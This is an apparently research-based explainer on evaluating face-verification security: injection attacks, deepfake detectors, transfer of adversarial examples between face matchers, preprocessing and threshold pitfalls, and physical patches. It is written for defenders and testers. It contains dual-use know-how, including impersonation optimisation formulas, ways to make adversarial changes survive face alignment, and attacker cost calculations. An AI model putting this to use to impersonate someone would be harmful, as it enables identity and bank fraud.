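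The labels also need careful reading. In a letter about its evaluation of the vendor FaceTec, Ingenium equates its own Level 2 with CEN's High, the third of CEN's levels. According to the letter, the laboratory tested enrolment through an app on an Android device, including the connection to FaceTec's server. A bank that lets customers enrol through a web browser would need separate evidence, because an attacker can choose the browser and ISO/IEC's draft describes virtual cameras as harder to install on a phone than on a computer.

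DHS's second rally could eventually allow a comparison between vendors. Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (2026) reported the expansion in September, when DHS was opening applications in stages. Singal reported in October that DHS had set benchmarks for deepfake detection, as it had for its other tests. These benchmarks are targets for products, not measured results. If DHS runs the detectors on stored video files, it will measure how well they recognise false content but not how well an app notices a virtual camera, so even a good score may be weak evidence of protection against injection as a whole.

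### A detector of fake faces and a detector of tampered devices

A hypothetical product detects every synthetic or altered face but never checks the device, while a rival detects every known way of tampering with a device but never examines the face. Neither requires the user to do anything, and the matcher accepts any good likeness of the victim.

| Attack | Face checks only | Device checks only | Both |
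|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, known delivery method | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Genuine recording, known delivery method | accepted | blocked | blocked |
| Deepfake, new delivery method | blocked | accepted | blocked |
| Genuine recording, new delivery method | accepted | accepted | accepted |

A laboratory that tried only deepfakes through known methods would pass all three systems. One that tried all four attacks equally often would measure a 50% success rate against each single-defence product, although their weaknesses differ. The product with face checks fails whenever an attacker has a suitable recording of the victim. The one with device checks fails once somebody finds a new delivery method, when even a crude deepfake gets through. Combining the two checks is better because an attacker then needs both the recording and the new method.

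The draft recommends combining the two defences, but its test can leave one of them unexamined. If a laboratory cannot make any delivery method work in the time available, it doesn't have to create the false content. The product with device checks could therefore pass without anyone discovering that it doesn't check faces. iProov makes a similar distinction between systems that block the pathway and systems that let the method through but detect the content. Ingenium established no delivery method against iProov's product, so the evaluation supports the product's device defences but provides little evidence about its face checks, which may be excellent.

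Testing each defence with the other switched off would close this gap. Laboratories could do this because the draft's rating system already allows for attacks developed with virtual camera detection disabled. Cryptography is harder to cover. According to the draft, an app cannot be sure its data comes from the trusted camera, so defences against delivery methods usually depend on cryptographic protection. But the draft excludes evaluation of how well developers have implemented that protection, so a buyer who relies on it needs a separate security assessment.

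### Whether a success rate means anything

A success rate can be useful for testing the injected content. If an app asks for head movements in one of 100 random orders, and an attacker has prepared one deepfake per victim showing a single order, each attempt has a 1% chance of matching. With one attempt on each of 1,000 victims, the attacker can expect about ten successes if nothing else stops the videos. So if software makes the attempts, ISO/IEC's draft seems too optimistic in suggesting that more than 100 possible orders can prevent attacks prepared in advance. A live deepfake can follow any order, though the draft notes that live fakes tend to have more visible defects.

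A rate averaged over delivery methods means much less, for the same reason as an average over types of fake. What matters more is how cheaply the attacker can repeat the one method that works. Let $F$ be the cost of finding a working attack, $n$ the number of accounts the attacker opens before the owner blocks it, $a$ the cost of each attempt and $s$ its chance of success. The average cost of an opened account is then about

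$$\frac{F}{n} + \frac{a}{s}$$

If a mask attack costs $300 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, with no development cost, each compromised account costs the attacker $30,000 on average. An injection attack with the same success rate might cost $50,000 to develop and 50 cents per attempt, which averages $100 per account over 1,000 accounts. Improving the detector so that the success rate falls to 0.1% raises this average to $550. Keeping the same detector but blocking the attack after ten accounts raises it to $5,050.

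## What it means for an adversarial example to transfer

A thief who can inject a file into the bank's selfie check can use their own selfie instead of a deepfake, with every pixel changed so slightly that a person sees no difference but the matcher accepts it as the cardholder. Such an altered image is called an adversarial example. To calculate the changes, the thief normally needs a copy of the matcher's neural network, which the bank keeps private. But an example built on one network often transfers, meaning that it also fools others. The thief can therefore build it on a surrogate, such as a free model from the internet, and hope that it transfers to the bank's matcher.

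### Moving a face in embedding space

Let $F(x)$ be a model's embedding of the picture $x$, scaled to length 1, and let $\delta$ be the change to the picture. Zhong and Deng (2020), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, write the attacker's two aims as optimisation problems. For impersonation, the attacker moves the picture towards a victim's picture $y$:

$$\min_{\delta} \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(y)\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

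For evasion, the attacker moves it away from another picture $r$ of the same person:

$$\max_{\delta} \lVert F(x+\delta)-F(r)\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The condition means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Zhong and Deng set $\varepsilon$ to 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 4% of the range. For embeddings of length 1, a smaller distance means a higher cosine similarity. The first attack therefore succeeds once the score reaches the target's threshold, and the second succeeds once the score falls below it.

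Such small changes can work because they are made to so many pixel values at once. Let $g_i$ be the rate at which the score rises with pixel value $i$. Changing each value by a small amount $\delta_i$ moves the score by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, which is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. A colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If they all affect the score equally, the best change moves it 37,632 times as far as changing one value by $\varepsilon$ would. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it only about 194 times as far, the square root of 37,632.

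The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of why examples transfer. Some of the signs will be different on another model. If they match for a share $a$ of the pixel values, the change has $2a-1$ of its full effect. A 60% match gives 20% of the full effect, which is still about 39 times as strong as random noise. Real networks are not linear and attackers take many small steps, but two models don't have to be very similar to share a weakness.

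### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the target's network can attack it directly, in a white-box attack. Other attackers can only submit pictures and learn from the replies. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes replies that give a similarity score from replies that give only the decision. An attacker who sees scores need not rely on transfer. A pure transfer attack uses no replies, so the target's owner sees nothing until the actual attempt.

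Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, divided this last kind of attacker by whether they know the target's training data, its architecture (the design of the network), or neither. The attacker builds the surrogate using their own substitute for whatever they don't know. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) uses a similar division for attackers of deepfake detectors.

Tong and colleagues tried evasion on systems that each recognised 100 people. The table gives some of their success rates for small changes to the whole picture and for coloured stickers added digitally to the cheeks and forehead.

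| Target and attack | Knows neither | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace, whole picture | 40% | 51% | 93% | 94% |
| FaceNet, whole picture | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| FaceNet, stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| ArcFace101, whole picture | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |
| ArcFace101, stickers | 4% | 4% | 8% | 95% |

They concluded that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. But the comparison was uneven. An attacker who lacked the training data still had other photographs of the same 100 people, so had little left to learn from it. Each system also started from the weights of a public face recognition model with the same architecture. An attacker who knew the architecture apparently started from those weights too, so part of the benefit of knowing the architecture may have come from sharing those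 weights.

### Counting only what the change achieved

A transfer test should count only the errors that the attack caused. For impersonation, let $C_t$ be the set of pairs of different people that target $t$ rejected before the change. For evasion, let it be the pairs of the same person that $t$ accepted. The transfer success rate from surrogate $s$ to target $t$ is then

$$\text{TSR}_{s\to t} = \frac{\text{pairs in } C_t \text{ that } t \text{ gets wrong after a change built on } s}{\text{all pairs in } C_t}$$

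with every decision made at the target's own threshold.

Many papers calculate an attack's success rate over all the pairs they tried, which credits the attack with errors the target would have made anyway. In *ADV-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) report results that show how much this can matter. They set each matcher's threshold for a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 100 and tested 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets. On one dataset, the matcher MobileFace accepted 13.6% of the pairs before anyone altered a picture, while FaceNet accepted 0.8%. The 1,000 pairs included only five victims, so a single victim who is easy to confuse with others could account for much of the 13.6%.

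If a share $b$ of pairs matched before the attack and the reported success rate is $r$, the corrected rate is at least $(r-b)/(1-b)$. The correction could lower an older attack's success rate against MobileFace from 51.25% to about 44%, but in the same comparison it could lower the rate of Ahmadieh and Karimian's own attack only from 96.2% to about 96%. Leaving out the correction therefore inflates the success rates of weak attacks the most. Zhong and Deng avoided the problem by starting with 10,000 pairs that the matchers had judged to be different people.

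### From a matrix to one number

A tester with several models can use each as the surrogate for every other, which gives a matrix of rates. Suppose the tester trains four matchers, with architecture X or Y and training set 1 or 2, and gets these results:

| Surrogate | Target X1 | Target X2 | Target Y1 | Target Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | – | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| X2 | 42% | – | 10% | 24% |
| Y1 | 18% | 8% | – | 30% |
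| Y2 | 6% | 14% | 36% | – |
| Mean over surrogates | 22% | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| Best surrogate | 42% | 50% | 36% | 30% |
| Best surrogate sharing neither architecture nor data | 6% | 8% | 10% | 6% |

A bank that uses X1 could truthfully report 22%, 42% or 6%. The 22% is a mean, which describes an attacker who picks a surrogate at random, and it would change if the tester added more unsuitable models. The 42% describes an attacker who has a model with the bank's architecture and knows to use it. The 6% is right only if attackers can obtain neither the architecture nor the training data, which a vendor can't safely assume if it started from a published model or trained on a public collection of faces.

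An attacker with several surrogates can also try an example from each. At least one of three versions of the same selfie would succeed against X1 between 42% and 66% of the time, depending on how much their successes overlap. If the successes were independent, the rate would be about 55%. None of the three summaries in the table accounts for this attacker.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

The most systematic test of this kind is by Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* It covers software that detects fake faces, one of the checks an injected deepfake has to pass. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on general images or on face recognition) and five sets of fake images. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fakes to make that detector classify them as genuine,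 then tested the altered images on all the others, which gave 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target. They changed no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255.

The table gives the success rates of two attacks, averaged over the 60 targets. AutoAttack is a standard collection of methods. CW–EOT looks for changes that still work after the picture has been slightly rotated, shifted, resized and blurred with noise. The rates count only fakes that the target had detected before the change.

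| Surrogates | AutoAttack | CW–EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 99.78% | 99.96% | – |
| Mean over all other detectors | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| All other detectors, best version of each image | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| Restricted set, best version of each image | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

In the last two rows, an image counts as a success if any of its altered versions fools the target. The restricted set excludes surrogates that share the target's architecture and those trained on all of the target's fake images. Its success rate is still 64%, compared with 7% or 20% for the means.

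That difference is partly due to the number of attempts. The restricted set contains 30 or 40 surrogates, depending on the target, so two attacks produce 60 or 80 versions of each image. If each of 60 versions had an independent 1.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. An attacker with one attempt and no way to tell which version will work should expect a success rate nearer the mean. Mamede and colleagues acknowledge this by describing these figures as upper bounds.

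The restricted surrogates also had more in common with the target than their name suggests. Half shared its pretraining, and all 60 detectors learned from the same set of real faces. The detectors' average AUC on a mixture of fakes was only 75.3%, where guessing gives 50%, so many of the fakes they caught may have been close to the threshold and easy to push across it.

### Why the same change fools different models

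Researchers have proposed that models share weaknesses because they learned from the same data, rely on the same features of a picture, or arrange those features in a similar way. These explanations overlap, since models trained on the same data can learn the same features, but each has some evidence of its own.

Mamede and colleagues tested the first by comparing pairs of detectors that matched on every other characteristic varied in the study. The table shows how many percentage points sharing a characteristic added to the success rate.

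| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Fake images used in training | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family of architecture | 3.73 | 7.12 |

All eight differences are statistically significant. The 3,540 pairs are not independent because they come from only 60 detectors, so Mamede and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by leaving out one detector at a time. They trained each detector only once, so they could not measure how much retraining would change the results.

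Shared data therefore matters, but how much depends on the attack. Under AutoAttack, architecture matters most, as Tong and colleagues also found. Under CW–EOT, pretraining and training data both matter more than architecture. The effect of pretraining is the most worrying for a company that buys a model and adapts it, because an attacker may be able to download the same pretrained model.

Adversarial examples can transfer between models that don't share training data. Zhong and Deng trained four face matchers with the same architecture on four different databases, and a basic attack transferred between 5% and 66% of the time. Some celebrities probably appear in more than one database, so the training data may have overlapped.

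Some of the evidence for shared features comes from adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that such models rely less on local texture and background and more on the object itself, and that examples built on them transfer better to other models. Presumably any competent model has to use the object, so a change that disturbs it is more likely to fool other models too. In *Sibling-Attack*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2023) found something similar for faces. They built examples to fool both a face matcher and a model that recognises facial attributes. These transferred to two other matchers 93% to 98% of the time, compared with 73% to 78% when the second task was also face recognition. Both versions had a second task, so adding one can't be the only reason for the gain.

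The third explanation, similar geometry, has the clearest mathematics. Suppose the target's embeddings are the surrogate's after a rotation $Q$, so that $F_t(x) = Q\,F_s(x)$ for every picture. The two models give completely different lists of numbers, but rotation preserves distance:

$$\lVert F_t(x+\delta)-F_t(y)\rVert = \lVert Q\,(F_s(x+\delta)-F_s(y))\rVert = \lVert F_s(x+\delta)-F_s(y)\rVert$$

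If two face matchers have the same feature geometry and use the same threshold, every example that fools one fools the other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proves a similar result for classifiers, then varies the correlations in the training data to test how transfer changes as the models' geometries become less alike. When the correlations led two models to arrange their features alike, 98% of attacks transferred. The rate fell to 33% with weaker correlations and to 5% with none. This is strong evidence that geometry affects transfer in such models, though production face matchers are far more complicated.

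*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) notes that several earlier papers also traced failed transfers to mismatched internal geometry, but disagreed about which aspect of it was responsible. Zhong and Deng's work suggests why the question matters for faces. They found that attacks on the embedding transferred much better than attacks on a model's training labels, with rates of 66% and 32% for one pair of models. Two matchers trained on different people have different labels, but both have to place pictures of the same person close together.

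### Pairs of face matchers

In 2020, Zhong and Deng made attacks transfer better by randomly switching off parts of the surrogate at each step, so that the example could not depend too closely on one network. Their results also show that transfer rates can differ greatly by direction. With the basic attack, examples built on a matcher trained on the VGGFace2 database fooled one trained on the WebFace database 66% of the time, but only 7% transferred in the other direction. With their strongest attack, the two rates were 97% and 85%, so most of the apparent difference between the two targets came from the weakness of the basic attack.

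Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, trained many versions of the surrogate, some starting from its existing weights and others from random weights, and built examples to fool all of them at once. The table gives impersonation rates on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, with a pixel limit of 10 and thresholds set for an FMR of 1 in 1,000. The first figure in each cell is for the basic attack and the second is for the new one.

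| Surrogate | Target IR152 | Target IRSE50 | Target FaceNet | Target MobileFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | – | 29.0% / 99.4% | 9.3% / 90.3% | 5.6% / 96.4% |
| IRSE50 | 32.3% / 74.4% | – | 15.5% / 89.8% | 79.1% / 98.3% |
| FaceNet | 7.8% / 42.6% | 12.5% / 65.0% | – | 5.4% / 56.9% |
| MobileFace | 5.3% / 67.7% | 73.4% / 98.2% | 7.5% / 90.8% | – |

Zhou and colleagues did not exclude pairs that matched before the change, but at this FMR there should be very few.

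Under the basic attack, success rates depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. MobileFace looks fairly safe if the tester uses IR152 or FaceNet, because adversarial examples made with those models succeed against it about 5% of the time, but examples made with IRSE50 succeed 79% of the time. The mean of the three rates is 30%, which is far from each of them. The new attack raises every rate in the table. The pair that transferred worst under the basic attack, from MobileFace to IR152, rises from 5.3% to 67.7%.

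Zhou and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained versions of the same matchers. For IRSE50, this training cut the success rate of examples built on MobileFace from 73.4% to 4.5% with the basic attack, but only from 98.2% to 66.4% with the new attack. A vendor that tested only the basic attack might therefore overstate how much the training helps.

Adversarial training sometimes didn't help. Examples built on FaceNet with the new attack fooled the ordinary IR152 42.6% of the time and the adversarially trained version 47.3% of the time. On a second set of photographs, they fooled the ordinary version 35.5% of the time and the adversarially trained one 29.9%, so the training probably made little difference to how well examples transferred from FaceNet to IR152.

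### A weak attack or a robust system

Transferability belongs to an attack, a surrogate and a target together, while robustness belongs to the target alone. For a pixel limit $\varepsilon$, define a system's robustness $R_t(\varepsilon)$ as the share of the pairs in $C_t$ for which no permitted change at all would fool it. (For a deepfake detector, the pairs are single images.) If some attack succeeds on a share $r$ of them, then

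$$R_t(\varepsilon) \le 1-r$$

A high transfer success rate therefore proves that a system is fragile, but a low one is almost no evidence that it is robust. Mamede and colleagues measured a mean transfer success rate of 7% under AutoAttack, which is compatible with a robustness of up to 93%. When they attacked the detectors directly, robustness was below 1% on average. Nearly every fake they tried could be altered to pass, but most of the transferred changes were the wrong ones.

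Because of the inequality, the 96% and 64% from the same study can be used to bound robustness. Each successful version of an image proves that a permitted change exists, whoever found it, so it is correct to combine all the surrogates and attacks for this purpose. The combined figures are poor forecasts of what one attacker would achieve in one attempt.

Low transfer rates are especially hard to interpret when the target model was adversarially trained. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained image classifiers. Examples transferred weakly from ordinary models to adversarially trained ones, but more strongly among the adversarially trained models, even when their architectures differed. Among those models, a simple attack did about as well as the best specialised method. If a company adversarially trains its matcher but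 tests it with ordinary surrogates, it may well measure a low transfer rate. An attacker could get a higher rate just by switching to an adversarially trained surrogate.

Training against one kind of change may not protect against another. Tong and colleagues retrained five systems with a defence against coverings on part of the face, then attacked each with full knowledge of it. Coloured patterns on a face mask still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five. On FaceNet, the defence cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24%, but it was considerably less effective against stickers and patterned glasses.

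### What a defender should report

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) finds that the field lacks standard evaluation criteria. Until it has them, a transfer rate is useful only with a description of the test that produced it.

The pixel limit and the threshold are the easiest parts to state. Ahmadieh and Karimian's attack has an average success rate of 85.9%, but it redraws parts of the face with an image generator and has no pixel limit. Their thresholds also allow ten times as many false matches as those of Zhou and colleagues, so the success rates don't show which attack is stronger. When Zhong and Deng tried one attack on a commercial service, its success rate fell from 80.5% at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 to 51.9% at 1 in 100,000. A bank should therefore ask for an attack's success rate at the threshold the bank will use.

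The defender should also list each attack and how long it ran, and give the architecture, pretraining and training data of every surrogate. These should include adversarially trained surrogates if the target is adversarially trained. The full matrix is better than any summary because readers can choose the surrogates they think an attacker could get. Two controls would make the results much easier to interpret. One is a direct attack on the target, which the vendor can run because it has the network. The other is random noise of the same size, which shows how many errors have nothing to do with the attack.

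For example, a vendor might take 5,000 pairs of different people that its matcher rejects at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, and allow changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel. Random noise produces 2 matches. Adversarial examples made on 12 surrogates produce 400 matches on average and 1,500 with the best surrogate, while a direct attack on the matcher produces 4,900. The vendor could advertise the average as 92% resistance to adversarial examples, even though the direct attack shows that at most 2% of the pairs are robust. The matcher's main protection is that attackers don't yet have a better surrogate, and they could get one as soon as somebody publishes a similar model.

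## Whether laboratory transfer rates predict attacks on deployed systems

Researchers usually measure transfer by giving altered pictures straight to a neural network. A bank's system adds steps that can each change the success rate. Its software first has to find the face in a thief's altered selfie, turn it upright, crop it and shrink it to the size the network expects, and then the bank applies its own threshold. If the thief wears a printed pattern instead of altering a file, the pattern also has to work through a camera.

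Much of the evidence comes from research on privacy tools, which alter photographs before people post them so that face search engines can't match the faces. This is evasion, and researchers score it as they would an attack, by the share of altered photographs that fall below the match threshold when compared with the originals. If that share is higher in the laboratory than on deployed systems, a bank relying on it will worry too much about the technique, and people who use the tools will be easier to find than they think.

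### The picture that the network receives

Deployed systems normally locate five landmarks on the face, then rotate, scale and crop the photograph so that the landmarks sit in standard positions. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) compared this with the tests used for 13 privacy methods from 2021 to 2026, drawing on the code wherever developers had released it. Only one method, TIP-IM from 2021, detected and aligned faces during testing. Most of the others shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size, or at best cropped a box around the face first.

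The researchers scored the same altered photographs both whole and as aligned faces, with thresholds set separately for a false match rate (FMR) of 1%. They tested four older face models, each with examples built on the other three. MI-FGSM, a standard attack from 2018, succeeded 54.8% of the time on whole photographs but only 24.4% on aligned faces. The success rate of the researchers' own attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell from 92.9% to 86.0%.

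Resampling lowered MI-FGSM's success by about 27 points, while cropping, which removes part of the alteration, lowered it by only about 5. Shrinking a photograph from 256 pixels across to 112 samples it at 112 positions across, and MI-FGSM fits a fine pattern to those positions. Alignment makes the face 1.28 times larger in the small picture, so the pattern is sampled at different positions. Moving the positions by half a pixel of the small picture, without changing the scale or crop, cut MI-FGSM's success on one model from 66% to 10.5%. The other attack makes coarser changes and lost at most 3.5 points.

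Some apparent transfer between networks may be an effect of resizing. Three of the four models take images of 112 by 112 pixels as input, while FaceNet takes 160 by 160. When Parlayıcı and colleagues made FaceNet read photographs at the same positions as the other three, MI-FGSM's loss under alignment grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points. Its adversarial examples had evidently benefited from the shared positions as well as from weaknesses the networks shared.

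An attack can fail just because the target system uses different software to find the face, as Croft, Du and colleagues found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025). They gave the attacker the target's exact network and varied only the face detector, using seven detectors and 3,000 photographs of 300 people. Nearly every example worked when both sides used the same detector, but success fell as low as 22% when the detectors differed. The 22% was for examples that the privacy tool LowKey built with a detector called Centerface, tested on a system using OpenCV's detector. When those two detectors were swapped, 92% worked. The thresholds allowed a false match rate of 5%, which makes evasion harder, so success might fall less at a bank's stricter setting.

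The alteration can also disturb the detector. When Croft and colleagues let the system find the face again in the altered photograph, using the same detector as the attacker, the crop moved slightly and LowKey's examples became more similar to the originals, with the average score rising from −0.58 to −0.30. In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues, similar movements helped the attacker by 2 to 4 points. They attribute the difference to how the attacker built the examples, since moving the crop weakens a change fitted to that exact crop, but a change fitted to the whole photograph doesn't depend on one crop.

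Compression reduces the success of strong attacks less than that of weak ones. Saving the photographs as JPEGs at a quality of 30 out of 100 cut MI-FGSM's success rate from 55.9% to 28.7%, but it cut the face-weighted attack's rate only from 93.2% to 92.0%. The formula for computing the resized pixels made little difference in tests by Croft and colleagues.

### How alignment changed the ranking

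Parlayıcı and colleagues found that alignment doesn't lower every attack's evasion rate by the same proportion, so published comparisons may not show which attack is best. The table gives evasion rates for four attacks, averaged over the four older models.

| Attack | Whole photograph | Aligned face |
|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 75.1% | 64.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 64.7% | 46.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 60.2% | 38.3% |
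| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% |

(MI-FGSM does better here than in the earlier comparison because they prepared the surrogates' inputs differently. It loses 36% of its success instead of 56%, so the size of the loss depends on such details.)

TIP-IM comes last by 42 points on whole photographs, but overtakes MI-FGSM on aligned faces. It builds its changes on an aligned face, so the usual test puts it at a disadvantage. Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted this before running the test, which makes their explanation more convincing. TIP-IM also had a smaller pixel limit, 12 instead of the others' 16. Even at the same limit, the usual test understated its performance.

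A difference between two success rates is a poor measure of how much alignment matters, because neither rate can go below 0% or above 100%. With a pixel limit of 8, alignment lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 2.7 points, because the attack hardly worked anyway. The drop was 22.2 points at a limit of 16, and only 5.2 at 32, where nearly every example succeeded by a wide margin.

The similarity scores give a steadier measure. Let $s_w$ be the similarity between an altered photograph and its original when the network receives whole photographs, and $s_a$ the similarity when it receives aligned faces. With thresholds $T_w$ and $T_a$, the altered photograph evades recognition by a margin of $T_w - s_w$ or $T_a - s_a$. Alignment changes the margin by

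$$(T_a - T_w) - (s_a - s_w)$$

For an unaltered photograph both similarities are 1, so the change is just $T_a - T_w$, which has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it leaves

$$\Delta = s_w - s_a$$

which contains no threshold. A negative $\Delta$ means that the altered photograph looks more like its owner after alignment, so the usual test overstated the attack. For MI-FGSM, $\Delta$ stayed between −0.028 and −0.037 across all the pixel limits, while the loss in success varied eightfold. It cannot tell a bank how many attacks will succeed, though. That depends on the threshold.

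### Thresholds copied from older code

Ten of the 13 methods use the same four thresholds, one for each older model. The thresholds first appeared in code from 2021, labelled as giving an FMR of 1%, and later researchers copied them, often to six decimal places. At these thresholds, Parlayıcı and colleagues measured an FMR of 0.8% to 2.0% on aligned faces, reasonably close to the label, but 2.3% to 5.4% on whole photographs. Photographs of different people often share a background and framing, which raises their similarity, so the thresholds for whole photographs should have been higher.

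Papers that report both impersonation and evasion attacks at the copied thresholds overstate impersonation and understate evasion, because those thresholds are too low. The copied threshold for the model MobileFace is 0.302, but on whole photographs an FMR of 1% needs about 0.402. Suppose an altered picture scores 0.35. At the copied threshold it matches, which is a success for an attacker impersonating a victim and a failure for one evading recognition. At the correct threshold it doesn't match, so both outcomes are reversed.

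Correcting the thresholds had a large effect on impersonation, cutting the success rates of two published methods, AMT-GAN from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM from 31.6% to 14.7%. The DiffAM result deserves caution because its developers had reported about 76%, and Parlayıcı and colleagues could not explain most of the gap. With correct thresholds, alignment made no clear difference to AMT-GAN and raised DiffAM's success rate by 8 percentage points. The large drops in attack success from alignment therefore apply to evasion, and give a bank no reason to expect that alignment will stop a thief from impersonating a cardholder.

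*Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still copies the old thresholds to test a tool that edits a photograph to match one of four other people. At those thresholds, unaltered photographs from one dataset already matched those people 10.4% of the time on average, and 23.1% of the time on MobileFace, although the stated false match rate was 1%. Some of the four may be easy to confuse with others. Excluding the photographs that matched before editing barely changes the tool's average success rate of 86.5%, but could cut an older attack's rate on MobileFace from 43.9% to 27%.

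Even a correctly measured false match rate of 1% is far too high for a bank. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder, as in Zhong and Deng's commercial test, but makes evasion easier. Impersonation attacks may therefore work less well against a bank's matcher than in the laboratory, while privacy tools, which rely on evasion, may work better.

### Two commercial services

If the loss comes from building an attack for the wrong input, an attacker can avoid much of it by accounting for alignment. Parlayıcı and colleagues modified both attacks to calculate their changes through the alignment step about half the time, with small random shifts in the landmarks. This took four lines of code in each attack. On aligned faces, MI-FGSM's success rose from 24.4% to 74.6% on the older models, and from about 2% to 47% on three newer models not used to build the examples.

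The researchers then sent about 100 altered photographs per attack to Face++, a commercial service from the Chinese company Megvii, and to Amazon's Rekognition. The laboratory columns below show results on one of the older models.

| Attack | Laboratory, whole photograph | Laboratory, aligned face | Face++ | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72% | 13% | 13.1% | 8% |
| MI-FGSM, rebuilt | 76% | 65% | 56.6% | 54% |
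| Face-weighted | 100% | 72% | 61.6% | 18% |
| Face-weighted, rebuilt | 99% | 99% | 88.9% | 74% |

On Face++, the usual test predicted a 72% success rate for MI-FGSM, but the measured rate was 13.1%. The corrected test's prediction was almost exactly right, though partly by luck, because with 99 photographs the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. Across all four attacks, the corrected test's predictions differed from the Face++ results by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 32 for the usual test.

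The corrected test was less accurate on Amazon's service, where its predictions were off by 24 points on average. It predicted a 72% success rate for the face-weighted attack, which succeeded 18% of the time. Alignment can't explain this gap, since the corrected test already includes it. Amazon's network also differs from the laboratory's, and the experiment can't separate the network's effect from that of any other processing. Comparing the original and rebuilt attacks on the same service avoids this problem, and rebuilding MI-FGSM raised its success rate by more than 40 points on both services.

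Choosing a threshold is also difficult on commercial services. Face++ documents a threshold for an FMR of 1 in 1,000, but 1.7% of 300 pairs of different people matched at that threshold, so Parlayıcı and colleagues set their own for an FMR of 1%. On Amazon's service, which scores similarity from 0 to 100, no such pair scored above 10. Any threshold from 10 to 90 was therefore consistent with an FMR of 1% or less, but the rebuilt MI-FGSM's evasion rate ranged from 9% to 65% across those thresholds. The table uses 80, the value Amazon documents for a match.

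Wang and colleagues also tested Face++ and a service from Aliyun, but they reported average confidence scores, which can't replace these success rates. An average can rise a long way without any picture crossing the threshold, or stay low while a few pictures succeed.

### Patterns worn in front of a camera

An attacker who cannot inject a file has to show the camera something physical, so lighting, distance, head movement and the camera itself also affect the attack. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on a commercial face recognition camera. Five volunteers each held a phone near their mouth, displaying a pattern built using three public face models. Patterns from three earlier attacks prevented correct recognition in 24% to 28% of trials, and two versions of a new attack did so in 48% and 56%.

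Sibling-Attack, one of the earlier attacks, transferred 24% of the time here, compared with 93% to 98% in Li and colleagues' digital tests. The comparison is loose, because those tests measured impersonation with changes to a picture file, while this one measured evasion with a small patch on a screen. Each rate here also comes from 125 trials with only five people, so one person who is hard for the camera to recognise could change it considerably.

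A physical test also needs to show how often the system fails without the pattern. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, used similarity scores from the face model ArcFace to build a grey forehead patch. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera in one-minute videos. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet, which was not used to build the patch, did so in 92% to 99%.

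The patch's reported success rate was higher on the unseen model than on its own surrogate. But Kaznacheev and colleagues give no error rate for the same people without the patch, and nobody can estimate one from the videos, even roughly. The result needs the same correction as an attack on pairs that already matched. If FaceNet normally fails on a tenth of the frames, a rate of 92% means that the patch succeeded on at least 91% of the rest. If FaceNet normally fails on nine tenths, that minimum falls to 20%.

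Their digital tests suggest that the problem is real. They covered foreheads in photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild with a meaningless rectangle, another person's forehead, or the patch, and measured how often each made the model miss a true match.

| Forehead covered by | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
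| Optimised patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

Another person's forehead alone defeated FaceNet about two-thirds of the time. Among the photographs that still matched with that forehead, the patch defeated at least 80% on ArcFace and at least 57% on FaceNet, so it clearly affects FaceNet in a way that an ordinary covering doesn't. But these results give no reason to think that the patch works better on FaceNet than on its surrogate, and FaceNet's high error rate in the videos may be mostly due to its poor performance on covered foreheads.

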